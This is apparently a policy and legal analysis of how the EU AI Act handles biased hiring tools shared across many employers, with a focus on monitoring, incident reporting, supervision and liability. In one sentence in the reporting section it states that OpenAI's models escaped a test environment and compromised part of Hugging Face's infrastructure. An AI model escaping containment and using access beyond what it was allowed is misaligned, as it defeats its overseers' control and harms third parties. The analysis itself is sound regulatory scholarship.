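The critics claim that if all firms use one algorithm, a person rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is false when firms compete for candidates. If the first firm hires its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

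A second claim, that monoculture leaves more people without work, holds only if varied algorithms would create more jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect that. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people are left without work whether employers all use the same algorithm or different ones.

Critics also fear that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out on a job even if no algorithm ranks them last. Someone whom every firm ranks second may never be hired if each firm has a different favourite. If nobody knows anything about the algorithms' biases, the risk to any particular group is the same with one algorithm as with many. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, monoculture is more dangerous. If none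 does, monoculture can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still can.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the possible objection that a single algorithm gives some people no chance at all. They answer that it can include randomness, and that candidates of unequal merit may not be entitled to equal chances anyway. They also doubt that the same people would stay jobless year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work.

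Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Several independent algorithms can together provide more information than one algorithm of similar quality. With a single system, employers may also never discover that it underrates certain people, because nobody hires them and sees how good they are. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection. In their simulations, combining the separate algorithms into one removed most or all of the disadvantage, but they concede that this may be impractical.

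The defence works well against the claim that monoculture must increase the number of people without jobs. It is less relevant to the CV example, where the complaint is about who loses out. If the 200 employers have a fixed number of interview places, the 2,000 that minority applicants lose go to other people. Hedden and Raghavan's result about groups also assumes the algorithm's bias is unknown, whereas the example specifies it. And they look mainly at who ends up with a job, while EU equality law also covers the criteria employers use to select applicants.

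One of their points does help with the CV example. They suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking. If all 200 employers use the same biased tool, somebody can find and correct a single fault for all of them, rather than having to find and correct separate faults in 200 slightly biased tools. But this advantage exists only if somebody looks at the tool's results across employers.

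### Correlated errors in language models

Buying from different suppliers protects employers from shared errors less than they might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

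Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because the same quarter would get every interview.

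When they simulated actual hiring, with one job per firm, their results supported part of Hedden and Raghavan's defence. Successful applicants were more likely to get a job they wanted if all firms used the same model. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random.

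To study which groups lose out, Bone and colleagues had ten language models from ten developers choose between pairs of fictional applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, systemically excluded 5.6% of applicants. Post-trained versions, which have been taught to follow instructions, excluded 17.3%.

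Most of that increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and qualifications, which is what employers want. But the post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, and they systemically excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. The models tended to favour black and female applicants, so not all the biases followed the familiar pattern. Bone and colleagues used short structured profiles instead of full CVs, and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial hiring tools. They conclude that individual firms can hardly identify a shared bias, and they want central regulators to run standard audits that compare firms.

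Shared training data may explain part of the problem. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a rare group of qualified people missing from the training data. Every model trained on that data may reject them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Retraining on the same data with a different random starting point can correct mistakes caused by chance in training, but it cannot add the missing people to the data.

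Asking a second model to check the first may also add little, because both may make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on a forecasting website, though the test was too weak to rule out a small effect. This is some reason to keep human judgement in a hiring fleet's process, provided recruiters form an opinion before they see the score.

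### What an overseer can see

While the Act was still a draft, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) made a related argument in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. They wrote that human oversight is useful only for problems that systematically lead to bad outcomes, and only if someone detects that the problems are systematic. They argued that AI systems produce too many results for people to check each one, and that people often react too slowly to prevent harm from an isolated error.

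The first part of that claim goes too far. A recruiter who reverses a plainly mistaken rejection before the software sends it has helped that applicant, whether or not the mistake is part of a pattern. The second part describes the CV example well, because the bias is systematic but looks like chance in a single employer's records.

The second premise of the argument for a gap was that the overseers whom deployers appoint cannot see errors that show only in the total. This is true of a small bias spread evenly over many modest-sized employers, but not of every fleet. A recruitment agency that screened 45,000 applicants a year would have as much data as nine of the employers in the example and would probably detect a two-point gap within a year. An employer with a badly configured copy could also find the problem alone if the effect was as large as the career-gap filter's.

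Where the premise holds, more training or more time per CV would not help, because the recruiter in Lyon lacks the other employers' figures. Putting nine employers' totals in one spreadsheet would probably reveal the bias, but the Act's monitoring rules determine whether anyone has to compile them.

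## Who must watch all deployments and report what goes wrong

The Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring a high-risk system once it is in use. This duty is the strongest reply to the argument for a gap, whose third premise is that no other duty in the Act makes a named party find and correct errors that show up only across all deployments together. In the CV-screening example, the provider is such a party, because it has to collect and analyse data on how its tool performs, and the Act does not limit that work to one customer at a time. But the duty is loosely worded, relies on data that employers do not have to supply, and suits some kinds of fleet much better than others.

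### The provider's monitoring duty

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a post-market monitoring system that will "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider judge whether the AI system still meets the high-risk requirements. When 200 employers run identical copies, those copies legally count as one system, so the provider must monitor how they perform together.

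Several other duties support this one. Article 12 requires the provider to build in automatic logging, partly to make monitoring possible. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor their own copies and, where relevant, inform the provider. Article 9 requires the provider to keep reassessing the system's risks using its monitoring data. If the provider has reason to think that the system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to fix the fault or take the system out of use. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

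Suppose each employer sends the provider its rejection totals by ethnic group every quarter. The first quarter covers about 25,000 minority applicants, and the tool rejects 500 more of them than it would if it rejected them at the same rate as everyone else, which is far too many to be chance. The provider could then remove the bias at every employer with one design change, even though no recruiter had noticed it.

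How much the provider must measure is less clear. Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but lists no measurements. The provider of a hiring tool would still struggle to defend tracking only crashes, customer complaints and average accuracy, without comparing results across ethnic groups. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and discrimination is the obvious one in hiring. The provider can hardly judge whether that risk is still acceptable without measuring it.

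The provider may also prefer not to look for faults, because it has to correct one only once it has reason to suspect it, and the deadlines for reporting an incident start when someone becomes aware of it. A provider that never compares groups will seldom have reason to suspect a fault or become aware of an incident. It would arguably be in breach of Article 72, but an authority would have to examine its monitoring arrangements to find that out.

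### Who holds the records

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control. If the screening tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls all 200 sets of logs. If each employer installs it on its own machines, each employer holds one set and the provider may hold none.

The Act does not require a private employer to send its logs to the provider. Under Article 72, deployers only "may" supply data. The closest duty is in Article 26(5), which requires deployers to inform the provider where relevant, but an employer that has seen nothing unusual has little to report.

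The provider can solve most of this itself. It can write data-sharing into its contracts, have the software send totals automatically, or ask for quarterly figures in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. A provider that claimed it lacked data would have to explain why it designed the product and contracts that way. To reuse applicants' data, the provider would also need a basis in data protection law, though its monitoring duty may supply one.

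The logs may not contain the right information either. Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A log from the screening tool might record only an application number, a score and a time. The provider could then calculate the overall rejection rate, but it could not compare rejection rates across ethnic groups or see how often recruiters overruled the score.

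### Data on ethnicity

Article 4a limits how a provider can compare ethnic groups. Providers and deployers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The permission for providers of high-risk systems refers to the bias checks in Article 10, which concern the data used to train, validate and test a system. It is uncertain whether the permission also covers information about real applicants that a provider collects after sale purely for monitoring. Deployers of high-risk systems have a separate permission that is not tied to Article 10, but it expressly does not require them to look for bias.

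An employer cannot send the provider a list of applicants with their ethnicity, because other parties are not allowed access to that data. It could probably send four numbers: the number of minority applicants, the number of other applicants, and how many in each group the tool rejected. Totals for hundreds of people are not personal data if nobody can identify an individual from them. An employer with three minority applicants would need to be more careful, because individuals are easier to identify from small totals.

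More basically, employers often do not know their applicants' ethnicity. They would have to ask, and some applicants would decline to answer. But the provider needs only a few of the 200 employers to take part. Nine typical employers would give it about an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap within a year, so it could recruit a small group of customers by offering them a discount.

The provider could also test for the bias without real people's data, by giving the tool thousands of pairs of invented CVs that differ only in signs of ethnicity, such as names, and comparing the scores. The result would hold for every employer that runs the same software with the same settings. But invented CVs may leave out whatever causes the bias in real ones, for instance a pattern of schools or career breaks that is more common in one group, so results from real applicants are still valuable, even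 if only a few employers collect them.

### The monitoring plan

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026, including a list of what they had to contain. The Digital Omnibus removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by saying it would give providers flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

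A binding template could have made every provider state how it would combine results from different deployers. A voluntary one can still recommend this, and an authority could ask a provider that ignored the recommendation how its own plan achieves the same thing. The Commission could probably settle what Article 72 means for fleets most easily in the guidance, since it has to write the guidance anyway and would not need to amend the law.

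### What providers must report

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
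- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also has to meet an outer deadline:

| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report, counted from awareness |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
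| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. This matters for an aggregate error, because a provider is unlikely to be able to explain a statistical difference across ten countries within two days.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. The screening provider should therefore tell the authorities before sending a corrected version to all 200 employers, and would be wise to keep a copy of the old one.

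Deployers have a smaller role. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the employer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties.

### When reporting begins

Formally, Articles 72 and 73 already apply, because the Digital Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III and these two articles are in Chapter IX. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

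In practice, the provider of a hiring tool probably has nothing to report under these rules until 2 December 2027, because Article 6, the basis for the high-risk classification, is among the postponed provisions. The exemption for systems already on the market also applies to the whole Regulation, so nobody would have a duty under the Act to monitor an exempt tool or report its incidents.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have started reporting serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The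 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission released a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and a policy brief written after May 2026 still refers to the guidance as a draft. The guidance is less urgent now that the high-risk duties have been postponed.

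### Which breaches of rights count

The Commission's draft guidance narrows the reporting duty for breaches of fundamental rights, the category of harm that matters most for the screening example. Article 3(49) covers harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment only if it is serious, but it does not set that condition for fundamental rights. On a literal reading, a provider might have to report every discriminatory rejection. The draft avoids this by making a breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that require no action.

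The draft's first example, a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, is similar to the CV case but more extreme. The CV-screening tool, by contrast, lets through 28% of minority applicants, compared with 30% of the others. A provider could argue that a two-point difference does not "significantly interfere" with anyone's rights. An authority could answer that each of the 2,000 people affected lost a whole chance at an interview. The draft contains no percentage or number of people that would settle the matter.

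DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry had already broadly criticized the definition of a serious incident for leaving many of its terms unclear. An early commentary, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, asked how anyone could uniformly assess when an incident becomes serious. The draft answers this in some detail for critical infrastructure and property, mentioning damage above 5% of the purchase price, but offers little more than a sentence and three examples for fundamental rights.

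### Is the screening bias a reportable incident?

The bias may not count as an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to uphold the performance stated in the technical documentation. If the provider documented that rejection rates for comparable groups would stay within one point of each other, a two-point gap is a malfunction. Without a documented limit, the provider could argue that the tool performs as it did when it was sold. This argument is weak, because the draft also lists misclassifications as examples and nobody intended the tool to prefer one ethnic group. Still, a provider has less to report if it promises less in its documentation.

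Causation is easier to show for the fleet than for any one person. The draft's test is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The bias accounts for only ten of the 360 minority rejections at each employer, so the chance that it caused any one of them is about 3%. If the harm is a particular person's rejection, nobody can show that the bias probably caused it. But the harm in point (c) is the breach of an obligation, and the tool clearly causes the difference between the groups. An authority that accepts this reasoning can require a report without first identifying the ten people.

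#### Large scale for whom?

The draft does not specify whether "large scale" refers to one employer or to the whole system. The bias deprives ten people of an interview each year at one employer, which few would call large, but 2,000 people across the system.

Some of the wording suggests that cases should be counted separately for each deployer. The provider must report to the authority where the incident "occurred", and if the provider does not know the place, the draft uses the deployer's business location. This suggests that an incident is an event at one deployer. Deployers also have their own duty to pass on incidents, and they can count only their own cases.

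The case for counting by system is stronger. Article 3(49) refers to the malfunctioning of "an AI system", which for unmodified software includes every copy. The draft says that one aim of reporting is to let authorities identify harmful patterns early, and that the scale and scope of the harm should generally be considered when judging seriousness. Counting by employer would also produce an odd result. A recruitment agency that screened all million applicants with the same tool would have caused a large-scale breach, while 200 employers that treated the same applicants the same way would have caused none.

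#### The same operator

If the bias is a widespread infringement, the deadline falls from 15 days to two. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms their collective interests in several countries. The first part of the definition covers harm to people in at least two Member States other than the one where the act took place or the responsible company is established. The second covers cases where the "same operator" commits the same kind of infringement at the same time in at least three Member States. The text does not join the two parts with "and" or "or", but a 2017 EU regulation on consumer protection has a very similar definition and treats them as alternatives.

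"Operator" covers both providers and deployers, so whether the definition fits depends on who committed the infringement. If the provider did, by supplying a biased tool or failing to correct it, one operator has harmed applicants in ten countries and both parts of the definition fit. If each employer did, by unfairly rejecting its own applicants, there are 200 operators, most of them active in one country, and neither part fits.

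The draft favours the first view, because it says that "act or omission" should cover anything causally related to the system. But the act must still be unlawful, and the EU's rules against discrimination in recruitment apply mainly to employers. The provider's own infringement would probably be a breach of the AI Act, such as poor risk management. A provider that knows about the bias and does nothing is in a much worse position, because it is then plainly in breach of Article 20.

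The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. Equal treatment in hiring is not among them, but it fits the draft's general description of an interest that a group of people share.

The draft also states that a widespread infringement triggers a report only if it is also a serious incident. The Commission's interpretation is defensible because Article 73(3) sets a deadline for the report that paragraph 1 requires, and paragraph 1 concerns only serious incidents. However, Article 73(3) mentions the two side by side, so it could be read as creating a separate duty. Under the Commission's interpretation, a fleet's infringement in ten countries need not be reported if it falls short of a significant, large-scale interference with rights.

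#### Ten authorities or one

Since the tool has rejected applicants in ten Member States, the provider must report to ten market surveillance authorities. If the employers are evenly spread, each authority is responsible for 20 of them and about 200 extra rejections a year. That would be enough for any one authority to see that the difference is not due to chance, if it has the figures.

Article 73 does not require a provider to include results from other countries in each report, although sending every authority the same document would be simplest. The authorities must in turn notify the Commission immediately, so the Commission is the natural place to combine ten national reports. The draft guidance's entry on this point is only a note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System". The final guidance would have to explain how that works.

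Some fleets have a simpler route. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Such a provider reports serious incidents only to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. This puts the whole fleet under one regulator, but the article does not mention forwarding the report to the other countries where applicants lost out, and the employers themselves stay under national supervision.

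Equality bodies may also become involved. When a market surveillance authority receives a report about fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect those rights in its country. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies can request documents created or kept under the Act, and the market surveillance authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspected a problem with the tool could ask for the provider's monitoring plan and results. It must stay within its jurisdiction, but the results for a single system may well cover all ten countries.

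### Harm from several systems

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one system and one occurrence. They argue that reporting rules based on a single culprit will miss some of the most serious risks, which come from systems reacting to one another or from many events adding up. They cite the Flash Crash, German fuel prices, and simulations in which language models sharing a fishery, a pasture or a water supply used up the resource faster. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

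They propose three changes:

- the guidance should recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between AI systems;
- reportable harm should include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harm from multiple occurrences;
- users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers should have a confidential way to report incidents.

The objection about single occurrences is only partly right. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes an ethnic group and a biometric system that "frequently" misidentifies people, and both harms occur over many decisions. Requiring a large scale would also make little sense if an incident were always one event. The draft could still be clearer. It quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which includes a "series of events", and says that the Commission wants to align with the OECD where possible. Adding those three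 words to the draft's own definition would remove most of the doubt about the screening example.

The objection about single systems is stronger. The draft defines incidents as deviations from planned performance, but the selling program in the Flash Crash did what its owner had programmed it to do. If two hiring systems interacted harmfully while each stayed within its documented limits, neither provider would clearly have an incident to report.

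However, better guidance would not bring most of these examples under Article 73. Share trading, fuel pricing and general coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so their providers have no duty to report under that article. Some of the cases belong under the rules for general-purpose models or under competition law. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe the guidelines as legally binding, but only Article 73 itself binds providers.

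Article 85 of the Act lets any person complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement, but the complaint has to allege that somebody broke the rules. A channel for reporting suspected incidents would be more useful to a researcher who noticed that several employers' tools rejected the same kind of applicant but didn't know who supplied the tools or whether anyone was at fault. Such patterns are often easier to see from outside, because no single company has the data.

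The most detailed proposals are in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* by Maartje Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian research institute Mila who also works for Microsoft. The paper deals mainly with agents from different companies. Article 72 already requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. Nugteren considers this progress, but points out that each provider examines only the interactions its own system encounters, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the findings.

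Two experiments she cites show the difficulty. In the first, researchers combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, and the pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when either worked alone. Testing each model separately would have missed most of these cases. In the second, the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed group task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step that went wrong 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to work through the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. A provider that sees only its own logs would presumably do worse.

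A model provider reports to the AI Office, while the provider of a hiring system built on that model usually reports to national authorities. If harm results partly from the model and partly from how the hiring company used it, each regulator receives only part of the explanation.

Nugteren recommends guidance on joint investigations that would specify when providers must cooperate, the minimum they should share, and what the AI Office does when an incident crosses borders. She also wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers so that investigators can establish which ones took part. Researchers, civil society and users would also have a way to notify authorities of suspected incidents. She would pilot most of this before writing it into standards. Her brief builds on the January article, and she thanks one of the article's writers for comments, so her support for third-party reporting is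 not independent confirmation.

These proposals would help most when several providers each hold part of the evidence. They would add little in the CV example, where one provider can compare its customers' results with only those customers' cooperation. Identifiers and joint investigations could also help with a flaw in a shared model, but only after someone suspects that the hiring, credit-scoring and exam-marking tools have a common problem. None of the recommendations makes anyone responsible for routinely comparing those tools.

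### Impact assessments before first use

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment covers the groups of people likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

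According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are not covered, so none of the 200 in the example has to carry out an assessment. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

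If 200 banks used one credit-scoring tool, each would have to assess it, but they would be unlikely to find an aggregate error. Each bank carries out its assessment before first use, when there are no results to combine, and considers only its own customers. A deployer must update the assessment if its elements change during use, but a bias too small for the deployer to see will not prompt an update. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider (SpringLex, 2024). This avoids needless repetition, but it also means that 200 banks could submit essentially the same document, with the same omissions.

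In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* opened a consultation on the form that deployers will have to use. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the duty to carry out the assessments begins on 2 December 2027. A standard form could make the assessments useful for overseeing fleets, because if each deployer names the system and its provider, an authority can find out which organisations in its country use the same tool. Neither the EU database nor Article 27 will supply that list for private employers, so the authority would have to ask the provider.

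### The third premise

The third premise is false for the screening example as long as the Act applies to the tool. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system, and Articles 9 and 20 require it to act on what it learns. The provider can get the information through its contracts, from a few willing employers, or by testing the tool on invented CVs. A provider that made no comparisons across its 200 customers would more likely be breaking the Act than benefiting from a gap in it. It is still unclear how closely the provider has to look, and the Commission could clarify this in the guidance due in September 2027.

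The premise is even weaker for a recruitment agency that builds and runs its own agents. It has the monitoring duty and the records, so it cannot blame customers for withholding data.

The monitoring rules are harder to defend for other fleets. Once an employer substantially modifies its copy of a system, the original provider no longer has to monitor that copy. If 200 employers repurpose a general office agent for hiring, each has to monitor only its own deployment, so it sees no more under Article 72 than it would have under Article 26. The seller of the agent could see all 200 deployments, but has no duty to monitor a high-risk system that it did not legally provide.

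When companies build products on the same model, each monitors its own product. The model's developer must track serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk, but it may never learn of an error too small to count as a serious incident at any one company. Developers of less powerful models do not have this duty. The third premise is largely true for these fleets, and it is also true for any older system that the Act does not cover because its design has not changed.

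## Who answers after the harm

Answering for harm can mean facing a penalty from a regulator, compensating the people harmed, or taking the blame inside an organisation. In the CV-screening example, a regulator could probably find a company to fine. The 2,000 applicants would struggle to get any compensation, and the employee most likely to be blamed is a recruiter who could not have seen the problem.

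### What a regulator can punish

Under the amended Article 99, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* page, providers that breach Article 16 and deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the screening provider is a medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million, equivalent to €600 for each extra rejection in a single year. A software group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

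A fine punishes a breach of duty, so the authority does not have to identify which applicants lost their chance because of the bias. It has to show a breach, such as the provider managing risks poorly or knowingly leaving the fault in place. The amount depends partly on how many people were affected, which gives authorities a reason to count applicants across the fleet. The employers in the example would probably not be fined, because each appointed a competent overseer and followed the instructions.

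Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million tier, does not list Articles 72 and 73, the monitoring and reporting duties most likely to expose an aggregate error. Member States must still set penalties for infringing these two articles, but they choose the amount. Authorities may be able to apply the €15 million tier through Article 16, which requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17, because Article 17 requires that system to include post-market monitoring. A provider that did no monitoring would therefore probably fall under that tier. The argument is weaker against a provider that monitored its tool but never compared results across ethnic groups.

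The problem does not arise where the AI Office is the supervisor, because the Digital Omnibus allows it to fine an operator under the higher tier for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)" (European Parliament and Council). Two providers could therefore face very different fines for the same failure to monitor, depending on who made the model inside their product.

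### Which regulator has the whole fleet

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, each in its own territory. Ten of them could investigate the screening tool, but a single authority with only 20 of the 200 employers in its territory could get the whole fleet corrected. Under Article 79, an authority that finds that a system poses a risk and breaches the Act, and thinks the problem extends beyond its borders, must tell the Commission and the other Member States. The provider must then correct every copy it has made available in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country, and the other countries must do the same unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

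Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises the provider when one company or group makes both the AI system and its underlying model. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, but not hiring. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

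| Fleet | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tool built on another company's model | National authorities | National authorities |
| Screening tool from the company that made the model | AI Office | National authorities |
| Agency that builds its own agents on another company's model | National authorities | The same authorities, since the agency is both |
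| Hiring, credit and exam tools from three companies, built on one model | National authorities for the tools, AI Office for the model | National authorities, with financial supervisors for the banks |

The AI Office has useful powers over a fleet. It can order a provider to keep data and give access to its system, and charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. It can also accept a provider's commitments and make them binding. For example, a screening provider might promise to collect totals from its customers every quarter and compare them. No article of the Act explicitly requires this. The AI Office must publish such decisions, so rejected applicants and their lawyers would learn of them.

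The AI Office's weak point is that it does not supervise employers. If they hold the logs, it needs help from national authorities, which have a duty to assist. A national authority that suspects the provider cannot act alone either. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The harm continues in the meantime, and at 2,000 extra rejections a year, a full four-month wait would add about 670.

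No single authority supervises all the tools that several companies build on one model. The AI Office can fine the model's developer up to 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, but only for breaking the rules on models. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that authorities send the information they already collect under the Act to the AI Office or another central body. Somebody there could then notice that complaints about a hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool concerned the same model.

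### Whether the regulators have enough people

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* report from September that the AI safety unit had about 40. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the whole AI Office had 125 people in late 2025, against a goal of 140, and that the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the Act. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for the enforcement team to grow from 36 to 160 by 2030.

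Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues found that its senior technical staff earn between $52,000 and $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute pays between $126,000 and $175,000 for comparable work. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure.

These figures mostly concern the supervision of powerful models. A hiring fleet is more likely to come before a national authority, and less is clear about those authorities. Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, which would also run a regulatory sandbox and a help desk. Many other Member States were still deciding how to organise their authorities when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote.

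A small staff can still act quickly when it knows where to look. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In the screening case, one statistician with totals from the 200 employers could find the bias in an afternoon.

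Officials may not know to ask for the totals. According to AI Founders, enforcement with so few officials is likely to be selective and to start from complaints. That would work for a chatbot that insults people, but it works badly for an aggregate error because the applicants who lost out don't know they have anything to complain about.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose one of the 360 minority applicants turned down in Lyon wants compensation. She knows software was involved, because Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them. She does not know whether she is one of the ten rejected because of the bias or one of the 350 whom an unbiased tool would also have rejected.

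She could first ask for reasons. Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her fundamental rights. As the deployer, the employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It might tell her that she scored 61, that the threshold was 65, and that her short experience in the sector accounted for most of the shortfall. Even if all of this were true, it would not show her that equally qualified applicants from another group tend to score slightly higher.

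She could also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, and the AI Office may use one to start an inquiry into a provider it supervises. But Article 85 does not entitle her to compensation, and she would be asking the authority to investigate based on one unremarkable rejection.

#### Product liability

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, looks more promising at first. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, who is liable for defects even if it took every care. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume some of these.

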